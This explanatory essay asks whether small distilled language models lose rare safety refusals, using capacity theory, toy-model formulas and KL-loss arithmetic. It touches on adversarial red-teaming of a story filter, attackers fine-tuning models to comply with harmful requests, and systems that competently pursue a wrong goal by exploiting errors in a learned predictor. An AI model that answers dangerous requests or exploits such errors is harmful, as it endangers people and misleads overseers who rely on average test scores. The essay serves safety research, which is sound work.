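# How a capacity-limited network decides what to keep, and whether rare high-stakes behaviours are dropped first

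## What is the argument that small students lose rare safety behaviours?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The error averaged over the examples is called the loss, and training only lowers this average. For example, if the network's job is to read handwritten digits, the loss on a picture of a 2 is high when the network puts most of its probability on 7 and low when it puts most of it on 2.

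A network with few parameters cannot learn everything that would lower its average training loss. This matters for AI safety because developers often build small, cheap models by training them to copy large ones. If a large model behaves well in rare, dangerous situations, the people who deploy the small copy want to know whether it does too. There is an argument that it probably doesn't, and that ordinary tests would not reveal the failure.

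### Features, capacity, teachers and students

A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent and use. Examples might be "has a closed loop at the top" for a network that reads digits, or "this request is dangerous" for a chatbot. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the term is loose, and avoids the problem by using small artificial networks in which each input number is a feature by construction.

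Features compete for room. Inside a layer of such a network, each feature *i* has its own vector, $W_i$, in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, *D*. When two vectors overlap, the presence of one feature produces a false signal of the other, and that error is interference. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature *i* as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

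which sets the size of the feature's own vector against its overlap with every vector in the layer, its own included. The result lies between 0 and 1 and reads as the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets. Two features at right angles in a plane get 1 each. Three features of equal length spread evenly around the same plane get 2/3 each. A feature with no vector gets 0. However one arranges the vectors, the capacities never add up to more than *D*, so six features in a layer of three neurons have at most half a dimension each on average. In a large language model nobody has the full list of features to put into the sum, and "capacity" there means, more loosely, the dimensions and parameters that features compete for.

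Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The idea goes back to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave it its standard form. A teacher that classifies pictures outputs a probability for every class. It might give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier one of being a carrot, and the ratio between them carries information that the label "BMW" leaves out. The student trains on a set of inputs, called the transfer set, using the teacher's probabilities as "soft targets". In one experiment, a large digit-recognition network made 67 errors on the test images.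 A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. These totals don't show which images the student gets wrong that the teacher got right.

Hinton and colleagues also ran into a mild version of this problem. A teacher might give one picture of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. They considered these probabilities valuable because they show which 2s look like 3s, but numbers so close to zero hardly affect the loss, so training barely pushes the student to match them. They therefore changed the loss by raising the "temperature", a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, which made the small probabilities large enough to matter. When they then shrank the student to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked better than high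 ones. They took this as a strong hint that a student much too small for its teacher does better when it ignores some of the teacher's information.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

Copying matters most in a family of proposals for building AI systems that are both very capable and aligned, meaning that they try to do what their operators want. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic cycle. A person, H, breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of a model, X, and combines the answers. Together, H and the copies of X form a slow, careful system that answers better than X can alone. Building this system is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X learns to produce the system's answers directly. H can then use the improved X to handle harder questions, and the cycle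 repeats. At first X answers at random and H does all the work. By the end, if all goes well, one fast model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest variant as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

The 2018 experiments used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of H. They showed that the cycle can learn such tasks almost as fast as training on the true answers, but they provide little evidence about whether caution survives the cycle. In listing their simplifications, Christiano and colleagues noted that the distribution of training questions "also determines how the model will allocate its capacity", and concluded that whoever runs the scheme must choose that distribution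 carefully.

Most critics have focused on other problems. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong has no real objection to the distillation step and says only that it might introduce some small "noise and error". The capacity argument implies a worse problem. Random errors would affect common and rare behaviours alike, and H could catch many of them by comparing answers from several copies. But if training always leaves out the same kind of behaviour, every copy has the same gap, and comparing their answers won't reveal it.

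### The argument in five steps

1. A student smaller than its teacher cannot hold everything the teacher does.
2. Training keeps whatever lowers the average loss most.
3. A feature's value to the average loss is its frequency (the share of training inputs on which it is active) times the extra loss that the student pays each time it misses the feature.
4. Some behaviours matter only on rare inputs where a mistake is catastrophic. They are worth little to the average loss, because the inputs are rare and the loss does not grow with the harm done in the world.
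5. So the student loses these behaviours first, and its average scores barely move.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in five needs arithmetic, and that a student that can't do arithmetic has 0.5 units of extra loss on each of those requests. Learning arithmetic then lowers its average loss by 0.1. Suppose also that one request in a million comes from somebody about to do something terrible, and that missing the danger adds 20 units of loss, forty times as much as failing at arithmetic. Learning to spot the danger lowers average loss by only 0.00002, five thousand times less than learning arithmetic. Each miss would have to add 100,000 units of loss for the two reductions to be equal. A test of 10,000 requests from the same stream has about a one per cent chance of containing even one of the dangerous requests, so the people running the test will most likely see nothing wrong.

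Small students commonly fall short of their teachers, and Hinton and colleagues report that a small student typically cannot match the soft targets exactly. (A student as large as its teacher doesn't have this capacity shortage, and developers do sometimes distil between models of equal size.) But this shortfall doesn't by itself show that the student has no room at all for some features. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' vectors overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows small networks doing this when each feature is rarely active. The argument therefore depends largely on whether superposition drops rare features or only makes them less distinct.

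The claim that training keeps what lowers the loss most has theoretical support. In the toy network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the most important features get a full dimension and the least important get nothing. The allocation depends on how much the loss falls for each additional unit of capacity, which is slightly different from a feature's total value, so a rare feature that needs very little capacity could be worth keeping. Before relying on step 2, one has to work out how training divides limited capacity among features, and then check that real networks learn frequent things first and forget rare things first.

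Steps 3 and 4 depend on how much a rare catastrophic mistake adds to the loss. The numbers above are only illustrative, and the true amount could be much larger or smaller. Step 4 also assumes that a rare behaviour needs its own feature, which may be false. A "someone could get hurt" feature is presumably active on many ordinary questions about medicines, ladders and car repairs, so a student that keeps it for those questions also has it for the one request in a million. I think the most doubtful point in the argument is whether a rare behaviour can survive this way, without loss weight of its own.

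The conclusion can be tested by checking whether safety behaviour goes first when developers distil or compress language models. If it does, designers might still keep rare behaviours by changing the loss function or the transfer set, since they choose both, and the frequencies in step 3 are frequencies in the data they choose. Amplification schemes distil many times, so it also matters what repeated rounds do to a decline in safety behaviour that is too small to notice after one.

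### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is a system's mean quality over some distribution of inputs, and worst-case performance is its quality on the single worst input. In 2018 Christiano argued that a powerful AI system needs more than a guarantee about its average performance, because it might quickly do irreversible damage. He argued that it must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability. He thought the difficulty of guaranteeing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might be impossible.

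Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, draw the same distinction. In the low-stakes regime no single action is catastrophic, so the goal is good average performance, while in the high-stakes regime the goal is to avoid the worst failures. Their project at Redwood Research shows how much average and worst-case performance can differ. They built a filter to stop a story-writing model from producing sentences in which anybody gets hurt. Before any training against attacks, the filter let an injury through in an estimated 0.003 per cent of ordinary cases. Someone sampling at random would have had to read about 30,000 examples to find one failure, but paid workers with search tools found one every 13 minutes.

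Christiano later made the low-stakes case precise. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has trained on its latest data. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall against an aligned model within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks like 1/√*T* as the system learns from its mistakes. Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect such a bound for neural networks, but no proof. If a single decision can ruin everything, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

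This changes how to interpret step 5. When stakes are low and the loss is a fair measure of harm, a small network that drops a feature needed once in a million inputs is using its capacity well. Dropping the feature becomes a safety problem only when a miss does far more harm than the loss reflects.

Christiano guessed that image classifiers under attack need more capacity for worst-case reliability than for a good average: the smallest network that gets every slightly altered picture right is probably bigger than the smallest that gets most of them right. He was more hopeful about catastrophes. A model can avoid disaster without getting every hard case exactly right, by leaving a wide margin and staying away from anything that looks irreversible, and many different models would satisfy such a crude rule. If he is right, the feature that guards against catastrophe may take little capacity.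 But even a small feature has to lower the average loss for the network to keep it.

### Failing to see the danger and wanting the wrong thing

Christiano also distinguished benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker, but it doesn't systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano cared most about malign failures. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones in the worst case, although he granted that they could be an existential risk in high-stakes situations, as human incompetence could.

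The capacity argument is mainly about benign failures, because nothing in its five steps gives the student a new goal. A student that has lost the feature "this request is dangerous" answers a dangerous request as helpfully as any other. The harm can be as great as if the student had intended it. A rough way to tell this student from one with the wrong goal is to state the danger plainly in the request. A student that merely failed to recognise the danger should then behave well, provided it still has the habit of refusing, while a student with the wrong goal has no reason to. Christiano's view that parts of a model which training never exercises cannot be intelligent also suggests that these failures are benign, since a neglected feature should then leave a gap rather than a schemer.

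The line between missing something and pursuing the wrong goal is not always sharp. Christiano described a system that predicts what a person would prefer and then searches all possible plans for the one with the highest predicted score. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search will tend to find plans that exploit the error. Suppose a small distilled student makes the predictions and has lost what the larger model knew about some rare disaster. The student has only failed to recognise the disaster, but the system around it is now competently pursuing the wrong thing.

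## How does training divide limited capacity among features?

The claim that training keeps whatever lowers the average loss most is exactly true of the simplest networks. Take a network with no nonlinear parts that squeezes *N* features into *m* numbers and then rebuilds the features from those numbers. Suppose that the features vary independently around zero, and that the loss is the squared error on each feature times a weight, $w_i$, which sets how much errors on that feature count:

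$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

If a network leaves out feature *i*, the best it can do is output zero for it. Its average loss on that feature is then the feature's weighted variance, $q_i = w_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's loss weight. If the feature is present on a share $p_i$ of the inputs and zero on the rest, its variance is $p_i$ times the average square of its value when present. So $q_i$ is the feature's frequency times the average loss from missing it when it is present.

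### Linear networks keep the top *m*

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most and discards the rest. According to *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018), no other linear transformation reconstructs the data with less squared error from the same number of components. The paper also cites a well-known result about linear autoencoders, which are linear networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow layer. When trained on squared error, they learn the same subspace as principal component analysis, although their individual weights need not align with the individual components.

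Multiplying each feature by $\sqrt{w_i}$ before the analysis accounts for the weights. Because the features are independent, the directions of greatest variance are then the features with the largest $q_i$. The best network keeps the top *m* features and discards the rest. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) start from this result for the linear case in *Emergent phases of superposition*.

One can see why nothing gets a partial share by writing the loss in terms of capacity. A linear network that projects its input onto *m* dimensions has the loss

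$$L = \sum_i q_i\,(1 - C_i), \qquad \sum_i C_i = m,$$

where $C_i$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of feature *i* that survives the projection. It equals the feature's capacity as Scherlis and colleagues define it. Each unit of capacity given to feature *i* lowers the loss by $q_i$, whether it is the first tenth of a dimension or the last. If one feature has a larger $q_i$ than another, moving capacity to it always helps, and it keeps helping until that feature has a whole dimension.

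So whether a linear network keeps a feature depends on how its loss weight ranks among the others, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. In the last section's invented example, arithmetic mattered five thousand times as much to the average loss as spotting the rare dangerous request, but a linear network with room for both would still keep both. It would drop the danger feature if *m* other features had even slightly greater loss weights.

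When features are correlated, the linear network keeps directions that mix them, so a rare feature can partly survive by varying together with a common one. The linear network also responds only to variance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data with a hidden direction that does not stand out in variance, and what a linear autoencoder learns from this data overlaps with that direction no more than chance.

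### Reverse water-filling

Information theory has a closely related problem. Suppose that somebody must describe a list of independent, normally distributed numbers using a limited number of bits, and wants the smallest total squared error. The numbers have variances $\sigma_i^2$. The optimal description sets a single level, μ, for all of them and gives number *i* the following bits and remaining error:

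$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mu}\right), \qquad d_i = \min(\sigma_i^2,\ \mu)$$

This solution is called reverse water-filling. The name comes from picturing each variance as a column standing in water of depth μ. The part under water is error that the description leaves in, and the part above the surface determines how many bits the number gets. A number whose column is entirely under water gets no bits, and the receiver guesses its average. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) gives the intuition that components with higher variance get more bits because they affect the total error more.

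With variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and a budget of three bits, the level settles at 1 and the numbers get 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. Assigning each bit in turn where it removes the most error gives the same split. Each bit cuts a number's remaining error to a quarter, so the first bit on the largest number removes 12 units of error. A second bit there removes 3, as does a first bit on the next number, while a bit on the third number would remove only 0.75. With six bits, the level falls to 0.25 and the third number gets one bit, but the fourth still gets none.

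As the bit budget shrinks, more components get no bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) finds that under very coarse compression, only the components with the largest variance get any. With a large enough budget, every component gets some. Unlike the linear network, this system shares its capacity among components, because each further bit spent on the same component helps less than the one before. It still has a cut-off, below which components get nothing.

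The usual derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a budget. The multiplier is a single number that sets the minimum benefit each extra unit of the budget must bring, and each item receives units until the next one would bring less than that. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) derives the common level this way for a source that switches between several kinds of signal.

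Park, Park and colleagues (2026) study the same sort of source in *PrismQuant*. They prove that when sender and receiver both know which kind of signal is present, the best scheme uses one water level for all kinds, and how often a kind occurs doesn't affect whether its components clear that level. A rare kind contributes little to the average error, but the sender also spends bits on it only when it occurs. Its frequency multiplies both the reduction in average error and the average number of bits spent, so it cancels out.

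A layer of a neural network has the same width on every input, so a dimension reserved for a feature that appears once in a million inputs is idle on the other 999,999. Rarity reduces the benefit of representing the feature, but not the capacity it takes up. Superposition reduces this waste by letting other features use the idle dimension. Another way is to switch on only some of the neurons for each input, so that the capacity used varies more with the input. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no direct test of whether features share dimensions less in such networks in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

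### One threshold for every feature

Scherlis and colleagues carry the budget argument over to nonlinear networks. Scherlis and colleagues treat training as the problem of minimising the loss *L* by choosing the capacities $C_1, \dots, C_N$, which together cannot exceed *D*. The capacities do not fix all of the weights, because rotating or rescaling the whole arrangement of feature vectors leaves them unchanged. So for each set of capacities they first choose the remaining details that make the loss smallest, and what is left is a loss that depends on the capacities alone. If extra capacity never raises the loss, the network uses all *D* dimensions, and a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the limit:

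$$\min_{C}\ L(C_1,\dots,C_N) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i C_i - D\Big), \qquad 0 \le C_i \le 1$$

The marginal value of capacity for feature *i* is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more. At the minimum, every feature is in one of three positions:

- Ignored, $C_i = 0$: the marginal value is at or below λ even for the first sliver of capacity.
- Shared, $0 < C_i < 1$: the marginal value equals λ.
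- Fully represented, $C_i = 1$: the marginal value is still at or above λ when the feature has a whole dimension.

If two features had partial shares of capacity and one had a higher marginal value, shifting a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss, so the network would not yet be at the minimum. A feature's marginal value can differ from λ only if the feature has a full dimension, and so cannot take more capacity, or has none to give up.

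λ is also the amount by which the loss would fall, per dimension, if the layer were slightly wider. A narrower layer generally has a higher λ, so features that cleared the threshold in a large teacher can fall below it in a small student even though nothing about the features has changed.

The threshold applies to the next unit of capacity, so a feature with modest total value competes very well for a tenth of a dimension if that tenth provides most of the feature's value.

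### Diminishing and increasing returns

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. Suppose two equally important features compete for one dimension, and giving a feature a share *c* of it reduces the loss by $\sqrt{c}$. Returns diminish, with the first half of the dimension reducing the loss by 0.71 and the second half by only 0.29. Splitting the dimension equally reduces the loss by 1.41 in total, compared with 1 if one feature gets all of it. If the reduction is $c^2$ instead, returns increase, with the first half reducing the loss by 0.25 and the second by 0.75. An equal split then reduces the loss by only 0.5 in total, so the network does best by representing one feature and ignoring the other.

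When returns to capacity are increasing, dividing a dimension so that features have equal marginal values gives the worst result, and enlarging any small imbalance improves it. Each feature therefore ends up with a whole dimension or none, and there is no superposition. The linear network has constant returns, which is the boundary between increasing and diminishing returns.

In the toy models that Scherlis and colleagues examine, sparse features (those that are zero on most inputs) have diminishing returns to capacity, while dense features have increasing returns. Sparse features are rarely present together, so interference from sharing a dimension seldom does harm, and a small share of a dimension already captures much of a feature's value.

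### The quadratic model

To get an exact formula, Scherlis and colleagues chose a network simple enough to solve. The correct answer for an input is a single number, a weighted sum of squared features:

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

The coefficient $v_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the network's *D* neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network outputs the total of these squares plus a constant. With fewer neurons than features, it cannot get every answer right.

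The shape of that distribution matters only through its kurtosis, $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is large when most of the variation comes from occasional large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is uniformly random on a share *p* of inputs and zero on the rest, its kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, so *k* = 11 means the feature is present on about one input in six.

Write $n_i$ for the squared length of feature *i*'s vector. The expected loss is then

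$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_i n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\right)$$

The left-hand sum is the cost of responding to a feature too weakly or too strongly. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference, and it vanishes for a feature with a dimension to itself. For a fixed capacity, the best length is $n_i = (k-1)v_i / (k-3+2/C_i)$, and the marginal value of capacity works out as $2(n_i/C_i)^2$. All the features that share must have equal marginal values, so they must have the same ratio $n_i/C_i$. Calling that ratio λ and solving for the capacity gives

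$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}, \quad \text{clipped to between 0 and 1,}$$

for *k* above 3. The λ in this formula is the threshold on a more convenient scale, and the marginal value of a shared feature is $2\lambda^2$. Its size follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to *D*.

With *k* = 11 and λ = 1, the formula becomes $1.25\,v_i - 0.25$. For a network with three neurons and five features of importance 2, 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, it gives 2.25, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.125. Clipping the first value to 1 and the last to 0 gives capacities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 3, as they must with three neurons, so λ = 1 is the right value.

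The marginal values confirm the three cases. The threshold is 2, and the values are 8 for the most important feature, 2 for each of the next three, and 0.5 for the first small amount of capacity given to the last feature.

The same formula shows what happens to these five features when the layer shrinks or when the features become denser or sparser (capacities to two decimal places):

| Importance | *D* = 3, *k* = 11 | *D* = 2, *k* = 11 | *D* = 1, *k* = 11 | *D* = 3, *k* = 2 | *D* = 3, *k* = 101 |
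|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

When the network shrinks from three neurons to one, the most important feature loses 30 per cent of its capacity and each of the middling ones loses more than 90 per cent. The argument about small students predicts roughly this pattern, with importance standing in for loss weight. At *k* = 2 the returns to capacity increase, and the three most important features get all of it. One of the two identical features, chosen at random, gets a whole dimension and the other gets nothing.

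The last column counts against the argument, because at *k* = 101, where features are present on fewer than one input in fifty, even the least important feature gets a small share. This follows from the loss formula, in which the first 2/(*k* + 1) of a dimension gives a feature half the benefit of a whole dimension. That is a sixth of a dimension at *k* = 11 and about a fiftieth at *k* = 101. When every feature is very sparse, a tiny share gives so much of the benefit that hardly any feature falls below the threshold.

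### Where the allocation is proportional

Scherlis and colleagues write in their abstract that the model represents less important features polysemantically (that is, in shared dimensions) "in proportion to their impact on the loss" and ignores some features entirely. People often shorten this to the claim that networks allocate capacity in proportion to how much each feature matters, which wrongly implies that every feature gets some. In the quadratic model, a feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 2λ/(*k* − 1), and a whole dimension if its importance is above λ. With *k* = 11 and λ = 1, the lower cut-off is 0.2.

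Between these two limits, capacity rises in a straight line with importance, but it isn't strictly proportional because the line starts at the cut-off instead of at zero. A feature of importance 0.6 gets half a dimension and one of importance 0.4 gets a quarter, so a feature with a third less importance gets half the capacity. Capacity becomes nearly proportional to importance only as *k* becomes very large and the cut-off shrinks towards zero.

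A bigger limitation for the question about rare behaviours is that all the model's features have the same distribution, so one feature can be more important than another but not rarer. The *k* = 101 column shows what happens when every feature becomes rare at once, not when a warning sign is rare and other features are common. Guo and colleagues did vary the frequencies in Anthropic's toy model, which uses a different nonlinearity called ReLU, and more frequent features got capacity first.

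### What the derivation assumes

The threshold rule does not depend on the exact definition of capacity, but it assumes that more capacity never hurts a feature and that some set of weights can achieve each possible division of the budget. It describes the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

In the quadratic model the first requirement holds, because the marginal value $2(n_i/C_i)^2$ is never negative. It is less certain to hold when features are correlated. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks in which correlated features help reconstruct one another, so their overlap is useful and giving each feature a more separate direction need not lower the loss.

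Scherlis and colleagues also prove that a single layer can achieve every division of *D* dimensions among its features. The vectors can always spread out evenly enough to give each feature its assigned share, with squared lengths proportional to the shares. These lengths minimise the quadratic model's loss, but other networks have different optimal lengths. In Anthropic's model, the features tend to form small separate groups, often pairs pointing in opposite directions. A feature's capacity stays at about half a dimension over a wide range of importances, so it changes in steps rather than smoothly.

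Scherlis and colleagues tested whether training finds the minimum by training networks with six features and three neurons, varying the sparsity and the importance of one feature. At *k* = 11, with the other five features at importance 1, the calculated optimum gives this feature nothing below an importance of about 0.29 and a whole dimension above about 1.92. The trained networks broadly reproduced the calculated map, including the abrupt switch between nothing and a whole dimension for dense features. The general shape stayed the same when the researchers replaced the squaring with ReLU or another common nonlinearity. But these networks are tiny, and training does not always find the best allocation. Shi and colleagues report work by Lecomte and colleagues in which features ended up sharing neurons although there was room for all of them, because random initial weights had put them together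 and training never separated them.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared a similar budget argument with some data from much larger networks. They looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, and took this as a sign that a neuron belongs mostly to one feature. They assumed that feature importance falls off as a power of rank, that isolating a feature more cleanly has diminishing (logarithmic) returns, and that the total isolation available grows in line with the number of neurons. Under these assumptions, the solution has the water-filling form, with a cut-off rank beyond which features get no isolation, and the number of cleanly isolated features grows more slowly than the network.

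Across language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7. A network with a tenth of the neurons would therefore have between a fifth and a third as many matches. In one family of models, all trained on the same mixture of text, the matching neurons in larger models responded more to code and mathematics and less to general prose.

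This support is indirect, because Dravid and colleagues built the model to explain the slow growth and did not derive it from how training adjusts weights. In their model, a feature beyond the cut-off gets no neuron of its own but can still be present in superposition, mixed with many others. Whether a network can use it in that state is a separate question.

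## How much does the loss charge for a rare catastrophic mistake?

In the toy models of the last section, the experimenter sets each feature's importance by hand. When developers distil a language model, the loss function and the transfer set determine a feature's importance, so we can estimate how much weight training gives to a rare refusal.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Distillation measures how far the student's probabilities, *Q*, lie from the teacher's, *P*, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

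$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outputs *c*. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the student gives little probability to an output the teacher often produces. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, average the divergence over the tokens of each answer and then over the inputs in the transfer set. Sort those inputs into types, and let $f_k$ be the share of inputs of type *k* and $D_k$ the average divergence on them. The loss is then

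$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(x)\big] = \sum_k f_k\,D_k$$

Learning to handle type *k* lowers the loss by at most $f_k D_k$, its frequency times its divergence. Neither factor depends on what people do with the answer. The loss is the same for a botched limerick as for an explanation of how to culture a pathogen if the student's probabilities are equally far from the teacher's in both cases.

### One refusal against one ordinary skill

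Suppose the teacher refuses a certain kind of dangerous request with probability 0.99 and the student refuses it with probability 0.01. If the answer is a single choice between refusing and complying, the divergence is

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 0.98\,\ln 99 \approx 4.5 \text{ nats.}$$

Suppose the refusal competes with an ordinary skill, such as formatting a bibliography, that the student needs on 1 prompt in 1,000. Having the skill saves 0.05 nats each time, so it lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats per prompt. If both take the same amount of capacity and the student has room for only one, it keeps the refusal when $4.5 f$ exceeds 0.00005, where $f$ is the fraction of prompts that contain the dangerous request. That happens when the request appears more than about once in 90,000 prompts.

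| Frequency of the dangerous request | Loss weight of the refusal (nats) | Compared with the ordinary skill | Dangerous requests per day, at a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 | 90 times larger | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00045 | 9 times larger | 100,000 |
| 1 in 90,000 | 0.00005 | equal | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000045 | 11 times smaller | 1,000 |

When the refusal is needed 1 time in 10,000, the student keeps it, even though the bibliography skill is needed ten times as often. The student drops the refusal when it is needed only 1 time in a million.

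The ordinary skill stands for the last feature that fits into the student, so the break-even frequency depends on the student's size. If a larger student had room for every feature down to a hundredth of that loss weight, it would keep the refusal at any frequency above about 1 in 9 million. Mixing in true labels makes little difference. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) gives the standard loss as a weighted average of the divergence from the teacher and the ordinary loss on the correct label. If the label on the dangerous request is a refusal, missing it gives a loss of about 4.6 nats on the label term too.

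### What the logarithm protects

The student retains the refusal so well at moderate frequencies because the logarithm in the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A student that refuses half the time has a loss of 0.64 nats per dangerous request. At a refusal rate of one in ten the loss is 2.2 nats, and each further tenfold drop in the rate adds about 2.3. The first section's invented example assigned a loss of 20 units to missing the danger, which was high, because a student would have to give the refusal a probability of about two in a billion to reach 20 nats.

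On the same curve, the last gains in reliability reduce the penalty very little. Raising the refusal rate from 0.01 to 0.5 removes 86 per cent of the penalty, though the student still answers half of the dangerous requests. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of dangerous answers by 90 per cent but reduces the penalty by only 0.07 nats per dangerous request. If that improvement took as much capacity as the bibliography skill, it would be worth the capacity only if dangerous requests made up more than about 1 in 1,400 prompts. A student can therefore keep a refusal and still be much less reliable than its teacher.

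### The gap between loss and stakes

At a billion prompts a day, a dangerous request that makes up one prompt in a million arrives 1,000 times daily. The teacher answers about 10 of these, and the student without the refusal answers about 990. In exchange, the student formats a million bibliographies a day slightly better. This trade lowers the loss, but it does more harm than good once a dangerous answer does about a thousand times as much damage as a clumsy bibliography, and for help with a weapon the ratio is surely far larger.

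Ordinary tests will mostly miss such requests, as the first section showed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these failures from small tests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested, so a test of a million queries might give a developer some idea of the failures to expect in a day of a billion. A forecast doesn't change the loss the student is trained on, but a developer who expects the failure can raise the refusal's weight before training, using methods that a later section covers.

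### The transfer set fixes the frequencies

The $f_k$ in the loss are shares of the transfer set, so requests that never occur in it have zero weight, however common they are in the world. If developers distil a model on mathematics alone, for example, the loss is the same whether or not the student would refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students which already refused harmful requests became more willing to comply after distillation on harmless tasks. A later section discusses whether a behaviour can survive at zero weight.

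Real transfer sets are also finite, so a rare request's frequency in the set can differ greatly from its true frequency. Several of the experiments below use a set of about 17,000 maths problems. A general transfer set of that size would have less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a one-in-a-million request. If it did contain one, that request would have a frequency of 1 in 17,000, well above the break-even point in the example. A student might then memorise that request, which would lower the loss as much as learning to recognise the danger would.

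Developers can also add such requests to the training data deliberately. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) repair models that an attacker has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They train the model to match the original safe model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks, and they choose how often harmful prompts appear in the mixture.

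The model predicts each token from the text before it, so every partly written answer is also an input. When the student trains only on answers that the teacher wrote, and the teacher always refuses, the student gets no guidance on what to do halfway through a harmful answer. On-policy distillation can provide that guidance, because the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. The developers still choose the prompts, so any kind of request they leave out still has zero weight in the loss. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, add that a capable teacher can give bad guidance after a mistake that it would not have made itself.

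### Full probabilities and sampled answers

Some developers can read the teacher's full probability distribution, while others have only the text it produces. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that training on sampled answers estimates the same objective without bias. Sampling makes a negligible difference for a refusal that the teacher gives 99 times in 100, since nearly every sample contains it, but it can miss behaviours that the teacher shows only occasionally. If the teacher adds a warning to 1 per cent of its answers to a certain kind of question, and the transfer set has one sampled answer to each of 100 such questions, there is a 37 per cent chance that no answer contains the warning. With full probabilities, the student is trained on that 1 per cent for all 100 questions.

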